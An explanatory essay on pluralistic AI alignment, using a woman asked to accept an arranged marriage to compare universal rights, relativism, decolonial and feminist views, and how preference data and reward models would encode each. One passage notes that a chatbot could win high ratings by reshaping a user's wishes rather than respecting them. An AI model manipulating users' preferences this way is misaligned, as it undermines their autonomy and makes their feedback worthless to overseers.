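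Delegates from outside the West helped shape the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon had leading roles in drafting it. The United Nations credits the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta with changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. It also credits Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan with championing the article that requires both spouses' free and full consent to marriage, as a way to combat forced and child marriage.

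But the delegates who drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did not represent the whole world. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule, and the delegates were diplomats and intellectuals whose views may have differed from those of people at home. Saudi Arabia objected to the wording on marriage and was one of eight states that abstained from the vote. The drafting history shows that some non-Westerners wanted these rights, but not that every culture accepted them. Even if only Westerners had written the declaration, that would not make the rights wrong, just as a claim about Asian values isn't right merely because its author is Asian.

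### Who has the power to decide?

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) ask who has the power to put values into AI. They use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that began under colonial rule and outlasted it. They say technology companies can resemble the capitals of old empires, which set the rules for their colonies. They point out that many of the people who label data for AI work for very low pay in formerly colonised countries, but acknowledge that the work can also bring economic development and flexibility.

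This critique also applies to diverse feedback. A developer can hire a thousand raters in Kenya and still make every design decision itself, so the raters change the data but have no power over how it is used. Mohamed and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which organisations bring people into a system on terms that exploit them. They want communities to develop systems jointly with the technical team and to have real ways to influence decisions and contest the results.

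Raters may not even control the form of the reward. A rater who compares two answers can't object to scoring each with a single number. *Culture in the Code* (2026) criticises models that treat people as rational agents making optimal choices based on quantifiable values, and questions whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values.

The critique still leaves a role for diverse raters, since it also allows for adding new kinds of knowledge to existing methods. But it offers less guidance on what to do when a community that gains power wants something unjust. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest" and against speaking for the oppressed. A developer that looks for local partners may find a ministry, a religious council or a group of male elders, each of which could claim to speak for everyone.

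### Minorities within minorities

Protecting a group from outsiders can leave its weaker members exposed to its stronger ones. Philosophers call these weaker members "minorities within minorities", and women are the most discussed example, even where they are not a numerical minority. *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, by the philosopher Susan Moller Okin, describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged or endangered cultures. A critical review in Times Higher Education summarises her as arguing that group rights strengthen a group's elite and keep its women subordinate.

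Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, because multiculturalism can mean tolerating communities that do not respect women's interests. The sociologist Saskia Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, argues that women in minority cultures may also feel oppressed by discrimination against the whole group. Reducing that discrimination could weaken the demand for group rights and help to fight norms that oppress women. A chatbot that treats a woman's culture only as a threat to her would therefore overlook the discrimination she may face as a member of that culture.

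The same concern applies to preference data. Most of the Indian raters for Community Alignment were men, so an unweighted average of their choices about marriage would give women less influence than men. Local text may not correct this. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found that language models writing in South Asian languages tended to praise marriage and stigmatise unmarried people, especially women. If a developer replaced Western assumptions with these attitudes, the chatbot could reflect local norms more closely but serve the woman who asked about her parents' choice less well.

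### When people have learned to want less

Giving women more weight would not solve everything, because people adapt their preferences to what they can get. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone with a more fortunate upbringing. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum shares this concern, and she and Sen would judge a life partly by a person's capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do, as well as by her satisfaction.

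Suppose 100 women compare a reply that recommends obedience with one that explains how to refuse. Most of them would lose their home if they refused, and 80 choose the first reply. Under the Bradley–Terry model, obedience gets a higher reward by ln(80 ÷ 20), or about 1.4. If the women had somewhere safe to go, perhaps only 40 would choose obedience, and its reward would be lower by about 0.4. Training on the original choices would therefore reward obedience as if the women believed it was a daughter's duty, when many chose it because they had nowhere safe to go.

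Better information would not be enough, since a woman can know all about refuges and still have none nearby. Gabriel also notes that rational, fully informed people could have aims that harm themselves or others.

But the idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. Upbringing shapes what everyone wants, including people who grew up with films about marrying for love, so an outsider could dismiss any choice they disliked as adaptation. Sen's observation is about deprivation, so the relevant evidence is whether the woman could refuse safely and support herself, not whether her choice seems traditional. A chatbot could ask her about this and tell her about options she may not know of, without assuming that she would refuse if she were free.

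A chatbot can also change what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system designed only to satisfy expressed preferences could get people's agreement either by respecting their choices or by shaping their wishes. If a chatbot talked the woman into the marriage, or out of it, she might still rate its advice highly afterwards, so her rating would not show whether it had respected her.

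### Whether to obey

Chatbots already tend to favour personal choice in cases like hers. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three chatbots ten dilemmas, including one about a respectable match for whom the user felt no emotional connection. All three strongly favoured personal choice in their advice on marriage. Across all ten dilemmas, the advice scored 4.23 for individualism, on a scale from 1 to 5, when an English prompt named no country, and 3.05 when the user said "I am from India". The two language models that scored the advice were told which country the user came from, which may have affected the scores. Ten dilemmas are also too few to establish a general pattern.

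Some of the tendency may come from assumptions about what marriage is. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) warned that presenting marriage as based on love can impose Western beliefs. *Sima AIunty* (2026), a study of AI matchmaking in South Asia, describes a view of marriage as a union of families, who consider community approval, shared customs and whether the marriage will last.

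Adding up everyone's preferences is one way to take the families into account. Suppose the marriage would cost the woman 6 points, and her parents and eight other relatives would each gain 1 point. The total favours obedience by 10 to 6. But Gabriel warns that automatically counting preferences about how other people should live can restrict those people's freedom. If only the woman's points count, the total favours refusal. Her relatives might answer that the marriage is part of their lives too, so deciding whose preferences to count means taking a position on what marriage is.

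| View | The reply its supporters would reward most |
|---|---|
| Universal human rights | Says that she may refuse, and helps her do so safely if she wants to |
| Overlapping consensus | Requires her free consent, and leaves open whether the match is good |
| Moral relativism | Applies the standards of her society, whatever they say about obedience |
| Communitarianism | Takes her duties to her family seriously and looks for a solution they can share |
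| Decolonial critique | Follows guidance that people in her community helped write and can change |
| Concern for minorities within minorities | Finds out what she wants without letting her relatives speak for her |
| Concern for adaptive preferences | Checks whether she has real alternatives before treating agreement as her choice |

Simply telling her to follow her heart would satisfy few of these people. That advice ignores her family, and even a defender of human rights has no reason to prefer it, since a woman who accepts a match because she trusts her parents' judgement has consented as fully as one who marries for love. Simply telling her to obey would satisfy only those who think her parents' authority outweighs her consent.

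Many of them could accept a reply that asks what she wants and what would happen if she refused. It would say clearly that nobody should force her to marry, and explain why her parents might favour the match. It could suggest asking for more time, meeting the man again or involving a relative whom both sides trust. If she were in danger, it would put her safety before family agreement and tell her where to find confidential help. Communitarians could accept such a reply in the many communities where an arranged marriage needs the couple's agreement. Decolonial critics might accept the content but still object if a distant company had written it alone.

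A relativist and a defender of human rights stop agreeing when a community's basic standards require the woman to obey even against her will. A relativist who applies those standards would have the reward function favour obedience, while a defender of human rights would rule that out. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that pluralism does not require absolute relativism, and that when values are fundamentally opposed, designing an AI system involves a moral choice that no optimisation can avoid.

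If the woman's father asked the same chatbot to help him explain why he thinks the match is good, most of the views in the table would allow it. If he asked for a message threatening to throw her out unless she agreed, the reward function would have to favour either his authority or her consent. The case for consent is stronger, because she would have to live in the marriage and the threat would make her agreement worthless as evidence of what she wants.
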